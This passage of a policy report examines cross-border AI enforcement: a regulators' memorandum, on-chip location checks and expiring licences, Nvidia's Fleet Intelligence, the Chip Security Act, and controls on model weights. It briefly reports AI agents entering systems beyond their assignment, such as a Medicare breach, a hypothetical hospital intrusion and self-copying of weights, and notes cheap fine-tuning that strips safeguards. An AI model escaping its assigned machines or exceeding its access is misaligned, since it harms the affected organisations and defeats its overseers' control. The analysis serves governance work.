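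2. **Notice.** A member that learns of an incident affecting another member tells it within 24 hours, through a contact office that is always open.
3. **Minimum documents.** Every member must be able to obtain and share owners' names, compute rental contracts, records of training runs, safety test results and agents' logs.
4. **Preservation.** On request, a member orders a developer or cloud provider to keep its records the same day. The e-Evidence Regulation allows 60 days for this, with a possible extension of 30.
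5. **Inspections and witnesses.** The member asking for help chooses the site and the people to interview, and its staff can attend.
6. **Help whatever the local law.** A member can't refuse because the conduct is legal in its own country.
7. **Limits on use.** Members use the information only to enforce safety rules, and ask permission before passing it on.
8. **Entry and refusal.** Other members check an applicant's powers before it joins. Anyone who refuses a request gives reasons in writing, and members can stop renting large amounts of compute to developers from a country that keeps refusing.

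Suppose A hears from a whistleblower that the developer is secretly training a model in C. Under these clauses, A could have the cloud provider's records frozen that day and see them within a week or two, while the run was still going. C's regulator could then inspect the data centre with A's experts present. If A had to rely on mutual legal assistance instead, the developer would probably have finished the model, and might have deleted the logs, before A received anything.

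The clause on notice would be the easiest to adopt, because it requires little more than a contact number and permission to call it. The clause on documents is much harder, because an institute that tests models by invitation can't promise to obtain records from an unwilling company. Keeping two lists, as IOSCO does, offers a way around this. Countries could join the notice system now and become full members once their parliaments had given a regulator the necessary powers.

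An AI memorandum could reasonably start small, as IOSCO's did with eight signatories. But without the United States it would lack the home regulator of most leading developers, and without Malaysia or the Gulf states it would miss some of the places where developers are most likely to rent chips.

### Trade secrets and national security

Developers will reasonably object that a shared file can end up with a competitor. A training log may reveal methods that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and some governments invest in AI companies of their own. This objection applies to some information much more than to the rest. To warn Australia about the Medicare breach, OpenAI had to explain how the agent got in and what it read, but not how it had trained the agent.

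For more sensitive material, the visiting regulator could read the files at the developer's office and take away only its conclusions. But the PCAOB insisted on keeping the documents it needed, because an inspector without copies has trouble proving anything later. An AI memorandum could let the lead regulator hold the copies and give other members access if a case went to court.

National security is the harder obstacle. A test report that shows how a model helps to make a biological weapon is dangerous in itself. In an article for the network, Canada's AI institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold details on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and ways of breaking safeguards. Five Eyes channels could carry some of this material, but that would exclude Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, which belong to the network.

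Governments may also want to hide what their own developers' models can do. A national-interest exception as broad as IOSCO's would let a country withhold almost anything about an advanced model. The exception should therefore not apply to notice of an incident that has harmed another member. A government could still keep the model's abilities secret, but it would have to tell the harmed country which system an agent had entered and how to fix the vulnerability.

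China would be especially hard to include, because its Data Security Law restricts what companies can hand to foreign authorities. Beijing did give way on audit papers, including those of large state-owned companies, when refusing threatened its companies' access to a market worth nearly $2 trillion to them. But Chinese AI developers have far less to lose in any foreign market, and their most capable models are probably more sensitive than a company's accounts.

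## Controls that travel with the chip

Foreign regulators may refuse to help or take too long. A government could depend on them less if part of the rule were built into AI chips, because the same check would then apply in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia or Texas. A modest version would require each chip to prove roughly where it is. A severe version would disable any chip whose licence wasn't renewed.

Hardware controls are at very different stages of development. Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

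### Timing a chip's reply

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is nearby. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank on AI policy, considers this the most promising way to check a chip's location. It is less precise than satellite navigation but harder to fake. A check has four steps:

1. **Challenge.** A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
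2. **Signature.** The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. **Identity.** The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip. Because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
4. **Distance.** The server converts the time the reply took into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so

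maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, and the chip is within 400 km. A cautious regulator would use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because some radio links are faster than fibre. The limit would then be 600 km.

The chip may be much closer than the limit. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip's computer take time to respond. Suppose a chip is 200 km from the server, the cable route is 300 km long, and the equipment adds 1 millisecond. The signal takes 3 milliseconds to travel the 600 km round trip, so the whole exchange takes 4 milliseconds and shows only that the chip is within 400 km of the server. Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone moved it.

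Delays can differ greatly between networks. *AI Compute Governance* describes a test from one place in British Columbia in which Amazon's servers replied several times faster than Microsoft's. A regulator can reduce this problem by repeating the check and keeping the fastest reply, and by using several landmarks. The reply time for each landmark places the chip within a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

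Estimates of how precisely a chip can be located vary. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports tracking, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). These figures may not conflict, since the first is a median and the second a best case.

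Either is good enough to show that a chip has stayed in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. A reply within 12 milliseconds would rule out Hainan even at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, and a single 4-millisecond reply there could still come from a chip in China. Even 20 miles is too coarse to separate Singapore from the nearest Malaysian data centres.

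The system would be cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 40 H100s. CSET's *Export Controls* reports that timed checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections, but that the best system would probably combine the two, with only a few inspections.

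### Where a chip is, who uses it and for what

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they do with it. Timing a chip's reply to a server can establish only where it is. If a developer in Beijing rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia, the timing check will correctly place all of them in Malaysia but won't show who is using them.

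Location checks could expose many of the chips that smugglers have taken to China. They would do nothing about the roughly equal amount of compute that Chinese developers seem to rent abroad. A government still needs cloud providers to check who their customers are.

A safety regulator cares most about the third question, which is also the hardest to answer. Software can already help where the data centre cooperates. Ansari cites classifiers that used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined ways to oversee models after training and found that 15 of 20 rely on technology already in commercial use, but that none was adequate against a data centre run by a capable state.

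### Licences that expire

Export controls are much less effective once a chip has arrived, but an expiring licence would still limit its use. The chip would count its own operations and stop, or slow down, when it had used up its allowance. To continue, its owner would need a new licence, signed with the issuer's secret key so that the chip could verify it.

An allowance of 10^21 operations would last an H100 about a month at 40% utilisation. If a developer refused an inspection, the issuer could decline to renew it, and the developer's computing power would run out within weeks wherever the chips were. No other control in this field would give a regulator so much power over a developer with no customers, bank accounts or staff within its reach.

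Ansari describes three designs:

- **Many small locks.** Engineers would scatter about 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each able to block essential functions. At under 40,000 transistors apiece, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Having so many makes the system robust, but no single protective casing covers them all.
- **One guard.** A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would watch everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
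- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations and data transfers. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest option and the weakest against a determined opponent, because Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults.

The licensing systems exist only in papers, though the counters are already in products. A review that Ansari cites found no working prototypes. Another estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system, and four more years to deploy it widely. If they started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may make more of its own chips, which would not include an American licensing system.

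Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring a licence to operate advanced AI chips. Somebody would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect, and the industry has not yet built a system to do this.

### Records of what a chip has done

A less drastic proposal would let the chip run freely but have it store evidence of what it ran. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, and that developers keep records of each training run. An inspector could later collect some snapshots and check whether the training the developer described would have produced them.

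The inspector wouldn't need to visit every chip. Suppose a country has 50,000 advanced chips and a secret training run used 10% of them. An inspector who read the records of 30 chips chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one from the secret run. This works only if the country's list of chips is complete, since a developer could otherwise train on unregistered chips.

Workload records that an opponent couldn't alter are also still at the research stage. Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model among the least mature mechanisms. The records would come too late to stop a dangerous run unless the chips sent them during the run.

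| Control | What a regulator would learn or gain | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed proof of identity | The chip is genuine and its software unaltered | In Nvidia's newest products |
| Timed location check | A maximum distance from a known place | Demonstrated on H100s; Nvidia offers a free tool that can estimate the country |
| Expiring licence | Power to stop the chip | Papers |
| Tamper-resistant workload record | Evidence of past training | Papers, though chips already have basic counters |

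### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has moved from offering location software to requiring it of some customers. In December 2025 it announced an optional tool for monitoring the health of chips in a data centre. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had also shown how the tool could estimate which country a chip was in, using signed proof of the chip's identity and the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers.

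The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, is free. A small program on each server sends data about the chips to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the program can't change settings, and has published the program's source code so customers can check this. Each chip also signs a description of its software once a day or on request, and Nvidia compares that description with the version it expects.

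On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia will also keep sending people to check customers' sites.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time. Nvidia doesn't publish how many of its chips are in use, but given its share of the world's AI compute, 100,000 is probably no more than a few per cent of them. Voltgrid News notes that the announcement gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing. The requirement also leaves out companies that use their own chips rather than rent them out.

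### The Chip Security Act

A company can drop a requirement like this when political attention fades, but the Chip Security Act would put one into law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China.

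Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and the Act was not law.

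According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version of the bill would require location verification for advanced chips before export, starting 180 days after it became law. The Commerce Department would have a year to study further measures, including protection against tampering and ways to verify workloads, and could require them within two years after that. If the president signed the bill at the end of 2026, location checks would start around the end of June 2027 and the further measures could follow by the end of 2029. That is earlier than most of the timelines Ansari cites for on-chip licensing.

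The Act may turn out weaker than its name suggests. According to Newsroom America, the draft would accept inspections, company statements or timed signals. A smuggler's front company would sign a false statement, so the Act's strength would depend largely on which of the three the Commerce Department chose.

The chip industry's trade association, SIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that country-level tracking is infeasible.

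### Security and privacy

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features could make American chips less secure. Unlike a flaw in one customer's software, a flaw in a feature required on every chip could affect all of them.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, replies that timed checks need no hardware changes and can use existing secure channels. The chip's owner would control the software and could see what it did. The bill also states that it must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. This is a good answer for location checks but not for expiring licences, which are kill switches by design because they stop the chip when they run out.

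Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that a chip can confirm its location without sending any other data. Fleet Intelligence also collects figures on power use, errors and how busy each chip is, from which a rival could learn something about when a developer was training a large model. A law could limit what the government receives to each chip's identity and approximate location. Workload records would be much more sensitive, and developers would have good reason to insist that inspectors read them on site.

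### Old chips and silent chips

Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, but it can verify identity and software only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older chips might be able to gain this ability. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions successful demonstrations on H100s, and AI Frontiers quotes a former Intel engineer who thinks Nvidia could add the feature with a modest update to the software built into its chips. However, people who have smuggled chips are unlikely to install the update.

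This problem shrinks as the stock of chips grows. If the world's AI compute doubled every year, the chips in use today would make up an eighth of the total in three years. Until then, a regulator would have to oversee older chips through sales records and inspections, much as it does now.

Someone with physical access to a chip can also attack it directly. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an attacker might extract the secret key that identifies the chip. They propose recognising chips by tiny physical differences instead, and their method correctly identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. Voltgrid News adds that a well-funded opponent could fake a chip's location.

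Ansari replies that the chips don't need to be tamper-proof. Anyone could break the seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment, but a broken seal shows the inspectors where to look. Similarly, if 200 of a customer's 10,000 chips stopped responding, BIS could send somebody to count them, and Nvidia could hold back the next order. This should work well against a company that wants to keep buying, and poorly against a government that already has the chips it needs and won't admit inspectors.

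A chip can also fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as having broken down or being switched off in a warehouse. When Megaspeed's chips seemed to be missing, Nvidia said it found nearly all of them in other warehouses, and a timed check would not have located them any sooner. A rule could require buyers to report where they store chips and to connect them within, say, 90 days of delivery.

### Nvidia's summons in Beijing

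On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator said it had summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

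Nvidia denied the accusation, and repeated in December that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The regulator didn't publish evidence of a backdoor. But two months before the accusation, American lawmakers had proposed tracking chips and said the technology already existed, so a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder whether the accusation was true.

China's distrust does little to weaken enforcement, since location checks are mainly meant to keep advanced chips out of China. The distrust matters more if it spreads to other buyers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips would preserve the world's trust in American technology. A bank in Brazil might accept a daily location check but refuse to depend on a licence that Washington could let lapse during a trade dispute. Some buyers would then look for Chinese chips, which carry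 no American controls.

For now, buyers want Nvidia's chips badly and have few alternatives. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with an office in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new American rules were "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would gladly install the software if it helped customers get their chips approved.

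Buyers would have more reason to trust a location system that Washington didn't run alone. The host country could operate some of the landmarks and see the same results as BIS, and independent engineers could examine the software. An expiring licence would need stronger protection, such as a rule that no single government could block a renewal. Such a rule would take away some of the power that makes the licence attractive to the United States.

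## When the model weights have already left

A control built into a chip can limit what that chip does, but anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them to a machine without the control. This makes weights the hardest part of an AI system to regulate. A one-terabyte model with a trillion parameters takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link and about 22 hours over a 100-megabit home connection, and it fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Every copy works as well as the original, and a regulator who gets one copy deleted can't know how many others exist.

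The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the weights matter more than the rest of the model. A model produces meaningless output without its weights, whereas its design is often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer. Producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of chips and several months. Anyone who copies the weights avoids that work and can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily.

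### Money, chips and banned files

Money and chips are easier to follow than weights, which can be copied while the original stays in place. When a saver moves €1 million from Geneva to Singapore, the money leaves Geneva and both banks record the transfer. When a smuggler takes a server from Malaysia to China, inspectors in Malaysia can no longer find it there.

Model weights are more like banned files. In May 2013 the US State Department, which licenses arms exports, told the Texas group Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a printable plastic gun. The group did so, but people had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, and file-sharing sites kept offering them. Online platforms catch many copies of illegal images by comparing uploads with the digital fingerprints of known files. This would work less well for weights, because changing a single number changes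 an ordinary file fingerprint, and compressing or retraining a model can change most of its numbers.

| | Can people copy it? | Can a regulator trace it? | Can a regulator seize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in a bank | No | Usually, through bank records | Yes, if the bank's country helps |
| AI chips | No | Partly, through sales records, inspections and location checks | Yes, where its officers can get to them |
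| Banned files | Yes, perfectly | Known copies on large platforms | Single devices, but not every copy |
| Model weights | Yes, perfectly | With difficulty, especially after changes | Single servers, but not every copy |

Unlike an image, a large model needs expensive hardware to run, which helps regulators. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. Those 16 chips cost about $400,000 and have a total processing performance of about 253,000, only 2% of the level at which the remote access rule starts to apply. Controls on compute could therefore stop a company from offering a stolen model to millions of people, but not a small group from running one copy.

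### The licence requirement for weights

The United States has tried once to license exports of weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS gave them their own export control classification number (ECCN), 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter would have had to answer four questions:

1. Did training take at least 10^26 operations? BIS left smaller models alone because computers all over the world already stored their weights, and foreign developers offered similar models.
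2. Were the weights secret? The control didn't cover published weights, or closed models less capable than the best published one.
3. Did the model have a link to the United States? American models did. So did models that a developer had trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export rules.
4. Who would receive the weights, and where? Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could receive them without a licence if they met security standards, except in Macau and countries under an American arms embargo. BIS would normally refuse a licence for anyone else.

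Under the regulation, this presumption of refusal applied only to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the allied group, although Trade Compliance Resource Hub describes it as covering every application.

An American developer that wanted to run its best model in Malaysia could have sent the weights to its own secure data centre there, but BIS would probably have refused a licence to send them to a Malaysian cloud company. Malaysian customers could have used the model over the internet in either case, because the rule put no new limits on remote access. BIS had long treated software the same way. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, offering a program for download abroad counts as an export, but letting foreigners use it on an American server generally doesn't.

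The control also covered relocation. A Chinese developer that trained a very large model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Beijing. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in a database of AI laws, includes a warning that cloud providers could be liable for assisting a violation. Providers that helped a customer from outside the allied countries train such a model were therefore to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. But the transfer would have taken minutes and looked like other encrypted traffic, so BIS would have had to rely largely on companies' records and whistleblowers.

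Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used under 10^26 operations, so the threshold would have missed them. The comparison with published models would also have quickly exempted closed models from the control. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), estimates that the best downloadable model is about three months behind the best closed ones, so a new leading model would have needed an export licence for roughly three months.

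Because published weights were exempt, a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil could have posted them online for anyone to download without one. Somebody could also have taken a published model, trained it privately with another 2 × 10^25 operations, and exported the result without a licence. That is twice the amount of training at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control "largely symbolic", which seems too harsh. A company that sells access to its best model has a strong reason not to publish it, so the control would still have covered the theft or diversion of secret models, which BIS feared most.

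It was never enforced, so nobody found out how well it worked. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS sent a partial repeal to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The licence requirement stayed in the regulations until the remote access rule removed it on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

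### Weights that a company moves between its own sites

Transfers inside one company are the easiest to regulate, because the same known company is responsible for the weights before and after the move. A state where the company is headquartered or sells its products can impose duties that apply wherever the company stores the weights. Two laws impose such duties. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

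The Diffusion Rule's security conditions were much more detailed. An independent assessor had to certify each year that the data centre met a demanding American government standard. The server core could have no windows, and the building needed either guards on patrol day and night or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The weights had to be stored on machines that held no other organisation's data. The operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access. A regulator could require developers to meet these conditions without reviving the export licence.

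The developer can pass on many of the duties by contract. If it rents a data hall in Riyadh, it can require the operator to accept inspections, keep access logs, report break-ins and wipe the machines when the lease ends. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and the host government could still seize the servers. Encryption protects stored weights as long as the keys are kept elsewhere, though the chips generally have to decrypt the weights to use them.

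A developer could also send its weights to a subsidiary in a haven and then sell the subsidiary. A rule on transfers should therefore treat the sale of a company that holds the weights as a transfer of the weights.

### Weights that somebody steals

A thief won't follow security rules, so the useful duties fall on the developer beforehand and on other companies afterwards. One condition of the Diffusion Rule would have slowed theft over a network by making operators limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole model within six months, operators could use it only for a narrow purpose, such as answering users' questions. For a terabyte model, that speed is about 63 kilobytes a second. At a tenth of that speed, the theft would take five years, and the model would be badly out of date by then. Such limits do little against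 an employee with a memory card, which is why the rule also covered staff.

Two early leaks apparently began with people who had permission to use the weights. In March 2023, about a week after Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta got some copies taken down, but the model remained easy to find. In January 2024, an employee at an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies where a copy came from. This can show which customer broke its contract, though it doesn't help recover the weights.

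Courts can sometimes punish a company that knowingly uses stolen technology, even if the theft happened abroad. Engineers who left Motorola's Malaysian office for Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, took source code and thousands of documents with them. In 2020 an American jury awarded Motorola about $765 million, which the judge later reduced. In 2024 an appeals court held that American trade secret law covered even Hytera's foreign sales, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. A company that sold Americans a service based on stolen weights could face a similar claim.

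However, trade secret law protects only information that is still secret. Once thousands of people have the weights, someone who downloads them later may have a good defence, so the protection weakens as the weights spread. A legislature could fill this gap by making it an offence to knowingly host, sell or run stolen weights. The offence would apply to cloud providers, model-sharing sites and businesses, most of which authorities can find and penalise.

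Cloud providers would also need to know about the theft quickly. SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and by then it could be far too late for providers to look out for the weights. A duty to report any theft of an advanced model within a day or two would be more useful. None of this would bind a government that stole weights for its own use, and the main limit on that government would be how many chips it had.

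### Weights that anyone can download

Regulators have the most influence before a developer publishes a model's weights, because afterward the developer can't recall the model or force anyone to install a safer version. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of an open-source model with systemic risk still has to test it and reduce serious risks before Europeans can download it.

After the weights are released, anyone can modify the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undermined a model's safeguards. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little computation to meet that threshold. A better test would be based on the effect of the change, so that a company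 offering a model without its safeguards would be accountable for it. The test would still not reach people who modify a model at home and tell nobody.

Businesses that build products on a published model are easier to find. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A company that sells a defective product based on a modified model may have to compensate people the product injures. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or representative can be liable. The directive doesn't cover free software supplied outside a business, so a hobbyist who posts a modified model would usually owe nothing under it.

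Companies that host models could have duties too. Ansari finds that retraining can remove the controls inside a model but that controls on the platform running it can remain. A cloud provider can still filter requests or close a customer's account. Checking customers who run models is harder than checking those who train large ones, because a provider handles huge numbers of small, automated requests. Hosts can't apply these controls when people run models on their own machines. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people use compressed models on ordinary computers.

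### For and against open publication

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for not restricting published weights in 2025. Small research groups could use them to study safety, and small companies had built good translation apps that leading AI developers lacked the expertise to make. Governments could examine the models for themselves. The bureau concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

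Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that poorer countries without advanced chips can download a small model and adapt it on ordinary servers. Without published weights, they would have to send their data to a foreign provider. Gomes also expects restrictions to push use into less visible places, such as unapproved tools and providers outside Western regulation. A regulator can at least see what people download from a well-known site, but not the private copies they pass to one another.

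The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. American prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Both examples show that people get around bans, but neither involved a ban on publishing weights. Such a ban would apply to developers, who are far fewer than users and much easier to find.

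The main argument against publication is that nobody can undo it. BIS warned that a terrorist group with an advanced model's weights could have the model's full abilities permanently. Gomes replies that the cheap attack on safeguards also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers retrain. This is a fair point about closed models, but OpenAI could block the customer and fix its service, which a developer can't do once it has published its weights.

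Whether a government should ban the publication of a model therefore depends largely on what people can already download. If a Chinese developer has published an equally capable model, an American ban would burden American researchers and deny criminals very little. But publishing the first model that gives amateurs real help with a biological weapon would give everyone that help at once. Even a few months' delay would be valuable in that case, because governments could use the time to prepare. A sensible rule would require tests before publication and forbid publication only when a model adds a serious danger to those already posed by available models.

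### Systems that leave their assigned machines

AI agents have sometimes acted outside the systems their operators assigned them, and one could in principle copy its own weights to another machine. The law can't punish the agent, so a person or company must be held responsible for what it does. Ansari distinguishes the developer of a model from the company that deploys it, the user, and anyone who has retrained it. A developer testing its own agent may fill all these roles. In other cases, a court might have to divide the blame between the developer and a customer that gave the agent too much access.

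Suppose a developer headquartered in country A runs an agent on rented chips in country C, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers in country D. D can claim jurisdiction because the harm happened there, but A can more easily force the developer to pay or hand over evidence. C can order the cloud provider to stop the agent and preserve its logs. Criminal charges might fail in any of these countries, since hacking laws usually require intent and the developer may not have intended the break-in. A civil claim for carelessness would be easier to bring, but a specific duty to stop the agent, warn the hospital and pay for the damage would be clearer than a general duty of care.

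If the agent's weights ended up on a stranger's server, the developer might have no legal right or technical means to delete them. The server's owner could switch the copy off, and should have a legal duty to do so once somebody reports it.
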